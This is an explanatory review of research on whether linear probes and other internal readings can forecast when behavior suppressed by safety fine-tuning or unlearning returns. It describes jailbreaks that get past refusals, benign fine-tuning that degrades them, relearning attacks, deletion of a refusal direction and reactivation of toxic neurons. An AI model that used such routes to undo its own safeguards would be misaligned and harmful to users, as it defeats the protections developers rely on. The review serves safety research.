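# Can probes predict when behavior suppressed by fine-tuning will return?

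## Suppression, probes and what would count as a prediction

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, partly to stop it from producing abuse, falsehoods, instructions for crimes or people's private details. Fine-tuning often changes the model's outputs but leaves much of the underlying information in place. Researchers can still read that information from the model's internal activity with linear probes, which are simple statistical models fitted to that activity. Suppressed behavior also tends to return after a carefully designed prompt or a little more training. It would be useful to know beforehand in which models and on which subjects this will happen, and probe readings are an obvious candidate for predicting it.

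A chat model will often refuse to give the average IQ of people in a given country. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) gave small open chat models a prompt that contained no question, "This document describes" followed by the country's name, and recorded the numbers the models computed at the last word. A linear formula applied to those numbers predicted the IQ figures the models gave when a trick prompt got past the refusal, with correlations above 0.8. These figures are the models' answers, not facts about the countries. The refused answer could therefore still be read from the models' internal numbers. Whether such a reading forecasts anything is a separate question.

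### How training suppresses behavior, and how it returns

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the desired answers to example prompts, including refusals, more probable. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. All of these objectives depend on the model only through the probabilities it gives to words, so they don't directly penalize internal information that doesn't affect those probabilities.

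Unlearning is a more ambitious form of further training, meant to remove chosen knowledge (the forget set) while keeping the rest. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main approaches. Some reverse ordinary training on the forget set to increase the model's error. Others train the model to answer "I don't know" or to give a replacement answer. Another, RMU, disturbs the model's intermediate computations on hazardous text.

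Suppressed behavior can return in several ways. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get around a refusal. Shrivastava and Holtzman used one with five worked examples of compliant answers and another with a role-play about an unfiltered character. Relearning is brief fine-tuning of an unlearned model to see how easily the removed knowledge comes back. Benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, describe a Llama chat model that refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, it starts planning the robbery. After the same amount of training on math word problems, it still refuses. A behavior can also return when users send a kind of input that the safety training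 did not cover.

*Suppression* means that training has made a behavior less frequent in a model's outputs, whether or not the information behind it remains. *Erasure* means that the information is gone, so restoring the behavior takes about as much training as learning it from scratch. *Recovery* is the return of a suppressed behavior after a jailbreak, further fine-tuning or a change in the inputs. Recovery after fine-tuning doesn't by itself rule out erasure, because fine-tuning can teach a model facts it never had. Studies of unlearning therefore give the same relearning treatment to a retain-only model, which was never trained on the forget set. If the unlearned model regains more than the retain-only model learns, that is a sign that the behavior was suppressed but not erased.

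### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token. Each layer adds to that vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state or activation and usually has thousands of entries. The model turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token.

A linear probe predicts some property from a hidden state $h$ by a weighted sum of its entries. If the property is a number, such as the IQ figure above, ridge regression will do. Stack the hidden states of $n$ examples as the rows of a matrix $A$ and put the target values in a vector $y$. The probe's weights are

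$$\hat{w} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the prediction for a new hidden state is $\hat{w}^\top h$. The constant $\lambda$ penalizes large weights. It matters because there are only a couple of hundred countries and far more entries in the vector, so without a penalty the probe could fit any set of numbers on its training examples.

If the property is a yes or no, such as whether a request is harmful, the usual choice is logistic regression:

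$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

Fitting a probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the known labels as probable as possible, again with a penalty on the size of $w$. Cao and colleagues fitted such probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then tested them on another 288 of each. A property is decodable if a specified probe predicts it on held-out examples better than a specified baseline does.

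Because fine-tuning moves the hidden states, it matters which model a probe was trained on. A researcher can fit a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one (a frozen probe), or train a new probe on the fine-tuned model (a refit probe). A refit probe that succeeds shows that the information is present somewhere, and a frozen probe that succeeds shows that it is also in the same place and format as before. A frozen probe's failure is harder to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe trained at one checkpoint degrades at another because the two may organize the same information differently. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning turned the directions that carry moral content in the OLMo-3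 model by about 40 degrees, while a linear probe for moral content still scored 100 percent. A turn like that could make a frozen probe less accurate even if no information was lost.

### Was it the model or the probe?

High accuracy can come from a probe's own capacity to memorize. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. The real task was to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each word a random part of speech, the same one at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies *selectivity*. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural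 network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task are almost no evidence about ELMo.

As a control for probes that predict numbers, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly permutes the target values, refits the probe, and averages over ten repeats. The most useful variant for forecasting is in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will rescue an answer when patched into another run. States from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between states and labels. Similarly, if suppressed behavior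 returns more often after one unlearning method than another, an analyst can shuffle outcomes only among models that share a method and check whether the probe still beats the shuffled control.

Control tasks are imperfect because they assume that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after a probe that ranked as highly selective on other tests reached 74.48 percent on the control. A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with chance too, since a probe that always answers "harmless" is right 90 percent of the time if 90 percent of requests are harmless. A study that reports the best result from forty layers should also report the best result from the same forty layers with shuffled labels.

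### Directions and the logit lens

Representation engineering is the name that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave to reading and changing a model's behavior through its hidden states. The simplest version needs no fitted classifier. Collect prompts that show a property and prompts that do not, average the hidden states in each group, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-} h(x).$$

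Many studies, including *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), then scale $v$ to length one. The product $v^\top h$ measures how strongly a new hidden state $h$ points in that direction. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the hidden states while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, pushes behavior the same way, and subtracting the component of $h$ along $v$ removes that direction from the hidden state. Zou and colleagues distinguish reading a direction from intervening on it. Reading gives a correlation, and only an intervention can show that the model's behavior depends on the direction.

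The logit lens decodes words from a hidden state instead of testing for a chosen property. It takes the matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and applies it to the hidden state at a middle layer, giving $W_U h_\ell$. If a supposedly forgotten name ranks near the top, the name is decodable at that layer. The method needs no training, which avoids the problem of probes that memorize, but it assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one. Barez and colleagues describe two successors that relax this assumption. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens estimates how a change in the middle state would, on average, affect the final layer. Neither shows that the model uses the decoded information. Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run or model into another,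 is a more direct check.

### What exactly is the probe reading?

Studies of suppressed behavior probe for different things. Some probe for the suppressed content itself, such as the IQ figure or a fictitious author's name that unlearning was supposed to remove. Others probe for the model's recognition that a request is harmful, or for a general disposition or trait. For example, Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or malice. Shifts along these directions during fine-tuning correlate with changes in the model's personality.

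Readings of content, harm recognition and traits have different expected relations to recovery. If suppressed content is still readable, the model could draw on it to produce the suppressed behavior again. More readable harm recognition might mean less risk, because the model can use it to refuse, or it might mean nothing if refusals no longer depend on it. A model can also register that a request for a synthesis route is harmful without having the route. A trait reading describes how a model tends to behave across many prompts, so it can't predict which erased fact is about to return.

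Models represent even harm recognition and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed text that follows it and starts the assistant's turn. Harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with other harmful requests at the first token, but with accepted, harmless requests at the second. The researchers then added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and steered the model as it answered. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Chua and colleagues replicated the separation in five model families.

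In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on OLMo-3, deleting the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on the test prompts from 25 percent to zero. The probe for moral content scored 100 percent throughout, so it gave no warning that refusals had disappeared. The model's moral judgments also barely moved (0.73 against 0.75). It is less clear how far this generalizes, since the more detailed causal tests covered only one model, and a Llama model in the same study seemed to base its refusals on broader moral content.

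A probe may also not measure the property it is named after. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why by comparing two scores, $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. $T$ is 1 when the target property is present and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the same for a nuisance that often accompanies it. Under $s_2$, every case with the property scores at least 1 and every case without it scores at most $\alpha$, so both scores separate the cases perfectly, but only $s_2$ changes when the nuisance alone changes. Klein also trained probes for good or bad service on restaurant reviews in which service and food usually agreed. In one model, rewriting only the part about food moved the scores of equally accurate service probes by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service. A probe for "forgotten knowledge" could similarly be tracking the topic of the question.

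### What a real prediction requires

For a probe's score to count as a prediction, researchers have to record it before the recovery attempt and measure the outcome afterward. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective. Researchers study the finished model, work out which internal quantity mattered, and then trace it back through saved checkpoints. This procedure can find real precursors, but it can also find a quantity that happened to rise first in the one run anybody examined. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the probe, the layer and the definition of recovery before looking at outcomes.

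Testing a prediction also requires variation in both the outcome and the probe's score. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained their probes on jailbroken answers and dropped the cases in which the jailbreak failed, because those left no number to predict. Their probe therefore estimates what a model will answer if it answers, but can't learn when the model will refuse. Cao and colleagues found that harmful requests were almost perfectly decodable at the end of the request in all 138 of their fine-tuned models, whether or not the models had kept their refusals, so this score can't be used to identify the models that had lost them.

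Finally, the probe has to improve on predictions from simple behavioral measures. A model that occasionally leaks a forgotten answer is probably easier to restore than one that never does, and counting leaks requires no access to hidden states. Song and colleagues therefore test whether their internal score still tracks later recovery after adjusting for two standard output-based scores, one for how well the model has forgotten and one for how useful it remains. Relearning is often quick, so the probe may also have to compete with a stronger alternative, which is to fine-tune a copy of the model and see whether the behavior returns.

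Two statistics recur in this literature, and a toy example covers both. Suppose five unlearned models each get a probe score, and then all go through the same relearning:

| Model | Probe score before relearning | Forgotten facts that returned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 50% |
| B | 0.7 | 60% |
| C | 0.6 | 20% |
| D | 0.4 | 30% |
| E | 0.2 | 10% |

Spearman correlation measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 to +1 (identical). By score the order is A, B, C, D, E. By recovery it is B, A, D, C, E. Four models are out by one place and one by none, so the squared differences in rank, $d_i^2$, add up to 4, and

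$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

That looks strong, but with five models a random ordering does at least this well one time in fifteen.

AUROC applies when the outcome is yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a model counts as recovered when at least 30 percent of the facts returned, then A, B and D are positives and C and E are negatives, which makes six pairs. The positive scores higher in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

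Both statistics measure only order, so a probe can keep its ranking while its scores shift across the alarm threshold. Cao and colleagues found this at the last token before the answer begins. The frozen probe's AUROC stayed at 0.981 or above, but in models with weakened refusals the original threshold missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests.

The table ranks whole models, which is what a developer choosing between unlearning methods needs. Someone worried about one dangerous recipe needs a forecast about a single fact in a single model, and someone running a live service needs one about the next request. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another. Model A could have the highest score because all of its facts are slightly exposed, in which case the score can't show which half will return. Testing 400 facts from one model is also not equivalent to testing 400 models,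 because the facts share a training history and their outcomes may be correlated. Song and colleagues tested the same internal signal on whole models and on individual facts. It predicted how quickly and how fully models recovered, but not which facts came back.

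## Theory and toy models: why outputs change before representations do

Nobody has a full list of what a real language model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to say what fine-tuning removed. Toy models avoid this problem because the researcher writes the rules that generate the training text. The researcher then deletes some rules and checks separately whether the model's output still follows them and whether its hidden states still encode them. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with small transformers and measured how long each kind of forgetting takes. Continual learning research calls the two kinds shallow and deep forgetting, according to the review in *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025).

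### A grammar with rules to delete

The training text comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that builds each sequence as a tree. A root symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols at the bottom. The model being trained receives only these 16 symbols, as tokens. In the main experiments, each position in the tree holds one of 24 symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of $m = 6$ pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols can expand into the same pair, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the whole tree from the tokens.

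Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in such sequences. They then deleted half the rules, leaving each symbol at each level with $m_{\text{keep}} = 3$ of its six expansions, and continued training on sequences from the smaller grammar. In this second stage, the deleted rules no longer occur in the data, but nothing explicitly penalizes them.

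To track behavior, the researchers sampled 8,192 sequences from the model at each checkpoint, parsed them with the original grammar, and measured the share of parse-tree nodes that used a deleted rule. This share starts at one half. They call this measurement the generation probe, although it uses outputs and not hidden states.

To track representations, they took a sequence $x$ from the smaller grammar and swapped the rule at one hidden node for a deleted synonym, which gives a new sequence $Rx$. The symbol at that node is the same in both, so a model that still understands the deleted rule should compute nearly the same hidden state for both. The measure is

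$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\big],$$

where $\hat h$ is the hidden state just before the last token, with each of its $d$ entries standardized. A value near 1 means that the model treats the deleted rule and its synonyms as interchangeable. For comparison, the researchers also swapped in a different symbol altogether, which shows how low $q^R$ goes when the meaning really changes.

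They also trained ordinary linear probes, refit from scratch at each checkpoint, to identify the hidden symbol at a node. The test was stricter than usual because the training examples used only kept rules and the test examples used deleted ones. A probe could pass only if the model still represented both in the same way.

### Fast suppression, slow loss

The deleted rules disappeared from the model's writing quickly, first at the bottom level and last at the root. The time for level $\ell$ grew as

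$$t_\ell \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\,\ell/2}.$$

With three rules kept, the root rules should take $3^{3/2} \approx 5.2$ times as long to vanish as the bottom ones. Learning time in pretraining depends much more on level. Above the bottom level, it grows roughly as $m^{\ell+1}$, so going from level 2 to level 4 multiplies it by 36, compared with 3 for suppression. Luo and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning can reuse the hierarchy that pretraining had to build.

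Meanwhile, the hidden states barely changed. $q^R$ stayed close to 1 after the deleted rules had disappeared from the outputs at every level, and started to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model still used the deleted rules to interpret its input, even though it no longer used them to generate output. When the researchers put deleted rules in the earlier part of a sequence and asked for a continuation that followed the kept rules, the model predicted the last token almost as well as the best possible predictor until $q^R$ fell.

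### Why the outputs can move first

A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose that the hidden states are fixed and fine-tuning can change only the final linear layer, which turns them into scores for the next token. For a context with hidden symbol $h$, the first step of training at learning rate $\eta$ changes those scores by

$$\Delta f_h \propto \eta\,\big[p_{\text{ft}}(\cdot \mid h) - p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid h)\big],$$

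the difference between the next-token probabilities in the new data and in the old. The outputs can adapt with no change in the hidden states at all.

The size of this difference also gives the order of suppression. At the bottom level, a token had about six possible successors with probability 1/6 each. After the deletion, three of them have probability 1/3 and three have probability 0, so all six have changed by 1/6. Higher up, many routes through the tree connect the context to the next token, and averaging over them blurs the change. With $v$ symbols, its typical size is

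$$\delta_\ell \approx \sqrt{\big(m_{\text{keep}}^{-\ell} - m^{-\ell}\big)/v}.$$

The second term matters less at higher levels, so the change shrinks roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{-\ell/2}$. If a signal half as strong takes twice as long to act, the suppression time grows as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, as observed.

The argument is secure only for the bottom level. Luo and colleagues trained a linearized copy of the network, whose features can't change. The copy matched the real network's timing at level 1 but was slower at every level above. So some feature changes do help suppress the higher rules, even though the synonyms stay together in the hidden states. Why the same formula fits those levels is an open problem.

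Some evidence from real language models suggests that much of the change happens in the output layer. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different parts of models during fine-tuning to find where forgetting happens. In five settings, 31 to 51 percent of it was in the output embeddings of rare tokens (the rows of the final matrix that score those tokens), and under 10 percent was in the body of the network for tokens in the same range. A probe on hidden states would entirely miss forgetting in the output embeddings. However, forgetting moved into the body when the fine-tuning data resembled the original training data.

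### How noise wears representations away

The hypothesis is that once the outputs fit the new data, the average gradient no longer favors or opposes the representation of the deleted rules. The weights still jitter because each batch is a random sample. The optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients so that every update has size about $\eta$. In $t$ steps, a weight travels about $\eta t$ if its updates keep the same sign, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their signs are random. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second.

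Suppose that suppressing a behavior takes 1,000 steps and losing its representation takes 1,000,000. Halving the learning rate would raise suppression to 2,000 steps and loss of the representation to 4,000,000. The behavior would then be absent from the outputs but still represented inside the model for about four times as many steps as before. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens this window, even relative to the time suppression takes.

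Luo and colleagues checked the prediction with three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. When they multiplied time by $\eta$, the curves for deleted rules in the outputs coincided. The curves for $q^R$ and linear-probe accuracy coincided when time was multiplied by $\eta^2$. They also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression leveled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression wasn't causing the decay.

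Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, can speed up the loss of suppressed representations. With learning rate $\eta$ and coefficient $\lambda$, it acts over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or 100,000 steps for $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. If noise would take longer than this to erase the representations, weight decay makes them disappear sooner. A pull toward the pretrained weights slows the loss, and a strong enough pull kept the linear probe near perfect for the whole run. Neither setting changed how fast the outputs adapted. Two models trained with different settings could therefore behave alike but carry very different amounts of suppressed information.

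### Relearning gets harder before the probe notices

Luo and colleagues then retrained their fine-tuned model on the full grammar and counted the steps until it used deleted rules almost as often as before. When they started after suppression but before the representations were lost, the rules at levels 2 to 4 came back faster than a fresh network could learn them. When they started after the representations were lost, only the root rules still came back faster than a fresh network could learn them.

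The bottom level never fit the pattern because a fresh network learns its rules in very few steps. The fine-tuned model had to undo the suppression first and always took longer. Comparing relearning with learning from scratch is therefore a poor test of erasure when the content is very easy to learn.

For forecasting, the important detail is that relearning times began to rise while the linear probe was still near 100 percent. Over that period the model was assigning the deleted rules lower and lower probabilities, although they had already vanished from its samples, and this took more steps to reverse. (The relearning experiment used a single random seed.)

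*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a formula that helps explain the delay. It applies to any class of answers, such as refusals, that the model gives with probability $p$. When training nudges the model's scores, the resulting change in $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$. This factor is about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$ and about 0.0001 at $p = 0.0001$, so the same nudge has about a hundredth of the effect at the lower probability. A deeply suppressed behavior therefore responds slowly at first, even if its representation is well preserved.

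The same theory implies that a model relearns a behavior faster the second time, even if its outputs show little trace of the first. Huang and colleagues found this effect for safety training, sentiment and emergent misalignment (broad bad behavior that follows narrow fine-tuning). Their derivation assumes that training on one example affects the model's predictions on another in a roughly stable way. In this derivation, the trace is in the model's conditional probabilities, which describe what the model would write given that it answers in the suppressed way. Someone with access to those probabilities might be able to measure the trace without a probe.

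### From the grammar to English and French

The grammar is artificial, so Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100. To test whether the model still encoded French, they compared its hidden states for French sentences with its hidden states for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets began to converge only after about step 100, which suggests that the model was losing information about what the sentences meant.

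Relearning slowed at about the same point. Before then, the model recovered its French almost immediately. From around step 1,000, it needed nearly as much training to relearn French as a model that had only seen English, the retain-only comparison that unlearning studies use. Results were similar with Turkish in place of French.

So the events happened in the same order, but the window was a different length. A hundred steps here is about 3.3 million tokens and a thousand is about 33 million, which is not much training. In two larger coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning against certain formatting styles produced the same separation only in some cases.

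All of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may disturb a model's internals less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted to science questions, and supervised fine-tuning did more damage to its existing circuits.

### Wrappers

Earlier work supports the idea that fine-tuning mostly covers up old skills. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of toy model in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They built the first with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly what the model could do and how. The second was a 3-million-parameter transformer that learned several tasks on strings from a grammar, including counting how often a given letter occurs.

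In the main experiment, the second model had plenty of practice at counting the letter *a* and almost none at counting *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could take a shortcut by counting *a* and adding one. After 10,000 steps at their lowest learning rate, it scored 99.9 percent on strings where the shortcut worked and zero on strings where it didn't. Its accuracy at counting *a* had fallen from 100 percent to 2.3 percent.

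The model still relied on the skill that its outputs suggested it had lost. A linear probe could recover the number of *a*'s from the hidden states about as well as in the pretrained model, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old behavior. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an intact skill a *wrapper*. Although they chose the neurons by their effect on counting *a*, deleting so few could hardly have created the ability to count from nothing.

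Retraining the model to count *a* was also quicker than teaching a control model that had started out counting *b*. It took 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of both letters. In the harder case, where pretraining had included almost no *b*, it took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for the control. Deliberately training the model to miscount *a* made little difference to how fast the skill returned.

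A more natural test used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues pretrained 91-million-parameter models on it and fine-tuned them not to write plot twists. The control had never seen a story with a twist. The fairest comparison is with the models that also practiced ignoring the instruction to include a twist, because they started relearning from the same rate as the control, 12 percent of stories:

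| Training on twist stories | Suppressed models (two runs) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 steps | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 steps | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 steps | 75%, 81% | 81% |

The model recovered faster than the control, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so measuring only at the end would have shown no sign of the old skill. These percentages are noisy, and the classifier that identified the twists was 92 percent accurate.

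Higher learning rates did more lasting damage. In the counting experiment, probe accuracy dropped only at the higher of the two main rates, and only in a model with almost no practice at *b*. The contrast was sharpest in compiled models. Even very gentle retraining revived the original skill after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, but the skill did not come back after fine-tuning at 0.1. This fits the idea that larger steps shorten the window, although the $1/\eta^2$ law may not apply there because the compiled models used an optimizer other than Adam.

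Both teams also tried a toy version of a jailbreak, with opposite results. Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with three different labels for the counting task and fine-tuned it under only one of them. Under the other two labels, the model could still count *a* perfectly if pretraining had included enough practice counting *b*. Luo and colleagues gave their model the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted rules, and it almost always continued with the kept rules. The suppressed rules were readable in the hidden states in both studies, but whether a prompt could bring them back depended on whether fine-tuning had left some route to them untouched.

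### Which changes come back first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at recovery inside the hidden states one direction at a time. They collect activations from the forget set and compute their principal components. These are perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in order of how much the activations vary along each, with variances $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models, the share of the change along $v_k$ that relearning has undone is

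$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

after $T$ steps, where $c$ is a positive constant. The activation approaches its old value exponentially, at a rate proportional to the variance.

If one component has 100 times the variance of another, and ten steps of relearning restore 90 percent of the change along the larger one, then $c\sigma^2 T = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$ for the larger component and 0.023 for the smaller. After those ten steps, the smaller component has recovered only $1 - e^{-0.023} \approx 2.3$ percent of its change, and it needs 1,000 steps to recover 90 percent.

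The proof treats activations as a linear function of the weights, which is reasonable only while the weights stay close to their starting values. It also assumes that a training step on one example moves the activations for other examples by about the same amount and in the same direction. Xiao and colleagues then argue that the training signal varies along the same principal components as the activations, in proportion to $\sigma_k^2$. If each step closes a fraction $c\sigma_k^2$ of the remaining gap, the fraction left after $T$ steps is $(1-c\sigma_k^2)^T$, which is close to $e^{-c\sigma_k^2 T}$.

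The last step is the weakest. The proof assumes that training pushes each component back toward its old value, but how much the signal varies along a component determines only how hard training pushes there, not the direction. The proof also requires relearning data with the same main components as the forget set. The formula therefore covers an attacker who retrains on related text, but provides little information about benign fine-tuning on unrelated data.

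Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B fit the general picture. Unlearning mostly changed the high-variance components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes but much less of the changes to other components. Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by steering unlearning away from those high-variance components. On questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy after relearning was 31.6 percent with this steering, 37.2 percent without it, and 37.6 percent when they steered away from the same number of random directions. The benefit depended on the underlying unlearning method, since adding the steering to plain RMU lowered accuracy only from 54.6 to 53.9 percent.

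### What this predicts for probes

If these models are a guide, suppressed content should be decodable in nearly every model after short fine-tuning, so its mere presence is a poor predictor of relapse. Suppose a probe finds the suppressed content in 98 of 100 fine-tuned models, and 40 of the 100 later relapse. Even if the two models without it both stay safe, finding it in a model raises that model's estimated risk only from 40 percent to 41. Cao and colleagues' probes for harm recognition had the same problem.

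A failed probe should be more informative, at least if it was refit. In the grammar experiments, most of the head start in relearning had disappeared by the time the linear probe failed. But few models will reach that point after a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate.

The toy results suggest comparing models that all pass the probe on quantities that still vary. These include how unlikely the suppressed behavior has become, which can be measured from output probabilities alone, and the learning rate, number of steps and weight decay, which are in the training log. Another is the share of the change that lies in high-variance components. Measuring it requires hidden states, and probe accuracy doesn't reveal it because a probe can read the same content from high- or low-variance components.

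## What can still be read from models after safety training

The toy models suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves most suppressed content readable. Researchers have also looked for such content in real language models, usually by recording a finished model's hidden states once and fitting a probe to them. These studies cover toxic text, refused answers, supposedly forgotten facts, and truths that a model has learned to contradict.

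### Toxic text

The best-known early study is of GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what changes inside the model when DPO trains it to avoid toxic text. They first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, using the original model's last-layer hidden states averaged over each comment. The probe classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly.

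They then used the probe to search the model's weights. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has a block of 4,096 neurons, whose combined output is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the incoming hidden state and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The value vector $v_i$ is what neuron $i$ adds to the hidden state. The key vector $k_i$ determines how much of it the neuron adds, since $m_i$ is large when $x$ points along $k_i$. Lee and colleagues picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Under the logit lens, the top ones decoded to insults, swear words and sexual terms. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last hidden state while the model wrote lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's own direction lowered it to 0.245.

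DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic examples for DPO came from GPT-2 steered with the toxicity probe, so DPO trained against the probe's definition of toxicity. Yet the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means the same direction.

The toxic neurons had become less active because small changes across many neurons in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the hidden states away from the toxic neurons' key vectors. Most of these changes pointed the opposite way from the offset but still contributed to it, because GPT-2's nonlinear function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative $m_i$ instead of zero, which reverses the sign of what the neuron adds.

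To check this account, Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons closest to the probe's direction and multiplied their key vectors by ten, so that the neurons would activate strongly again. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started. The model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO.

So DPO had left GPT-2 able to write toxic text. But neither the weights nor the probe would be much use for forecasting. DPO discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, so we should expect nearly identical weights after any successful run, whether or not the toxic behavior later returns. The probe measures how well hidden states distinguish toxic comments from others, and a system can make that distinction without ever writing toxic text, as a good content filter does.

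Later work found that the toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the lead author of the GPT-2 study, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three larger models. The researchers set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to those neurons' average values after DPO, and changed nothing else. If DPO works by quieting these neurons, this should remove most of the toxicity.

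| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | After changing only the toxic neurons | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

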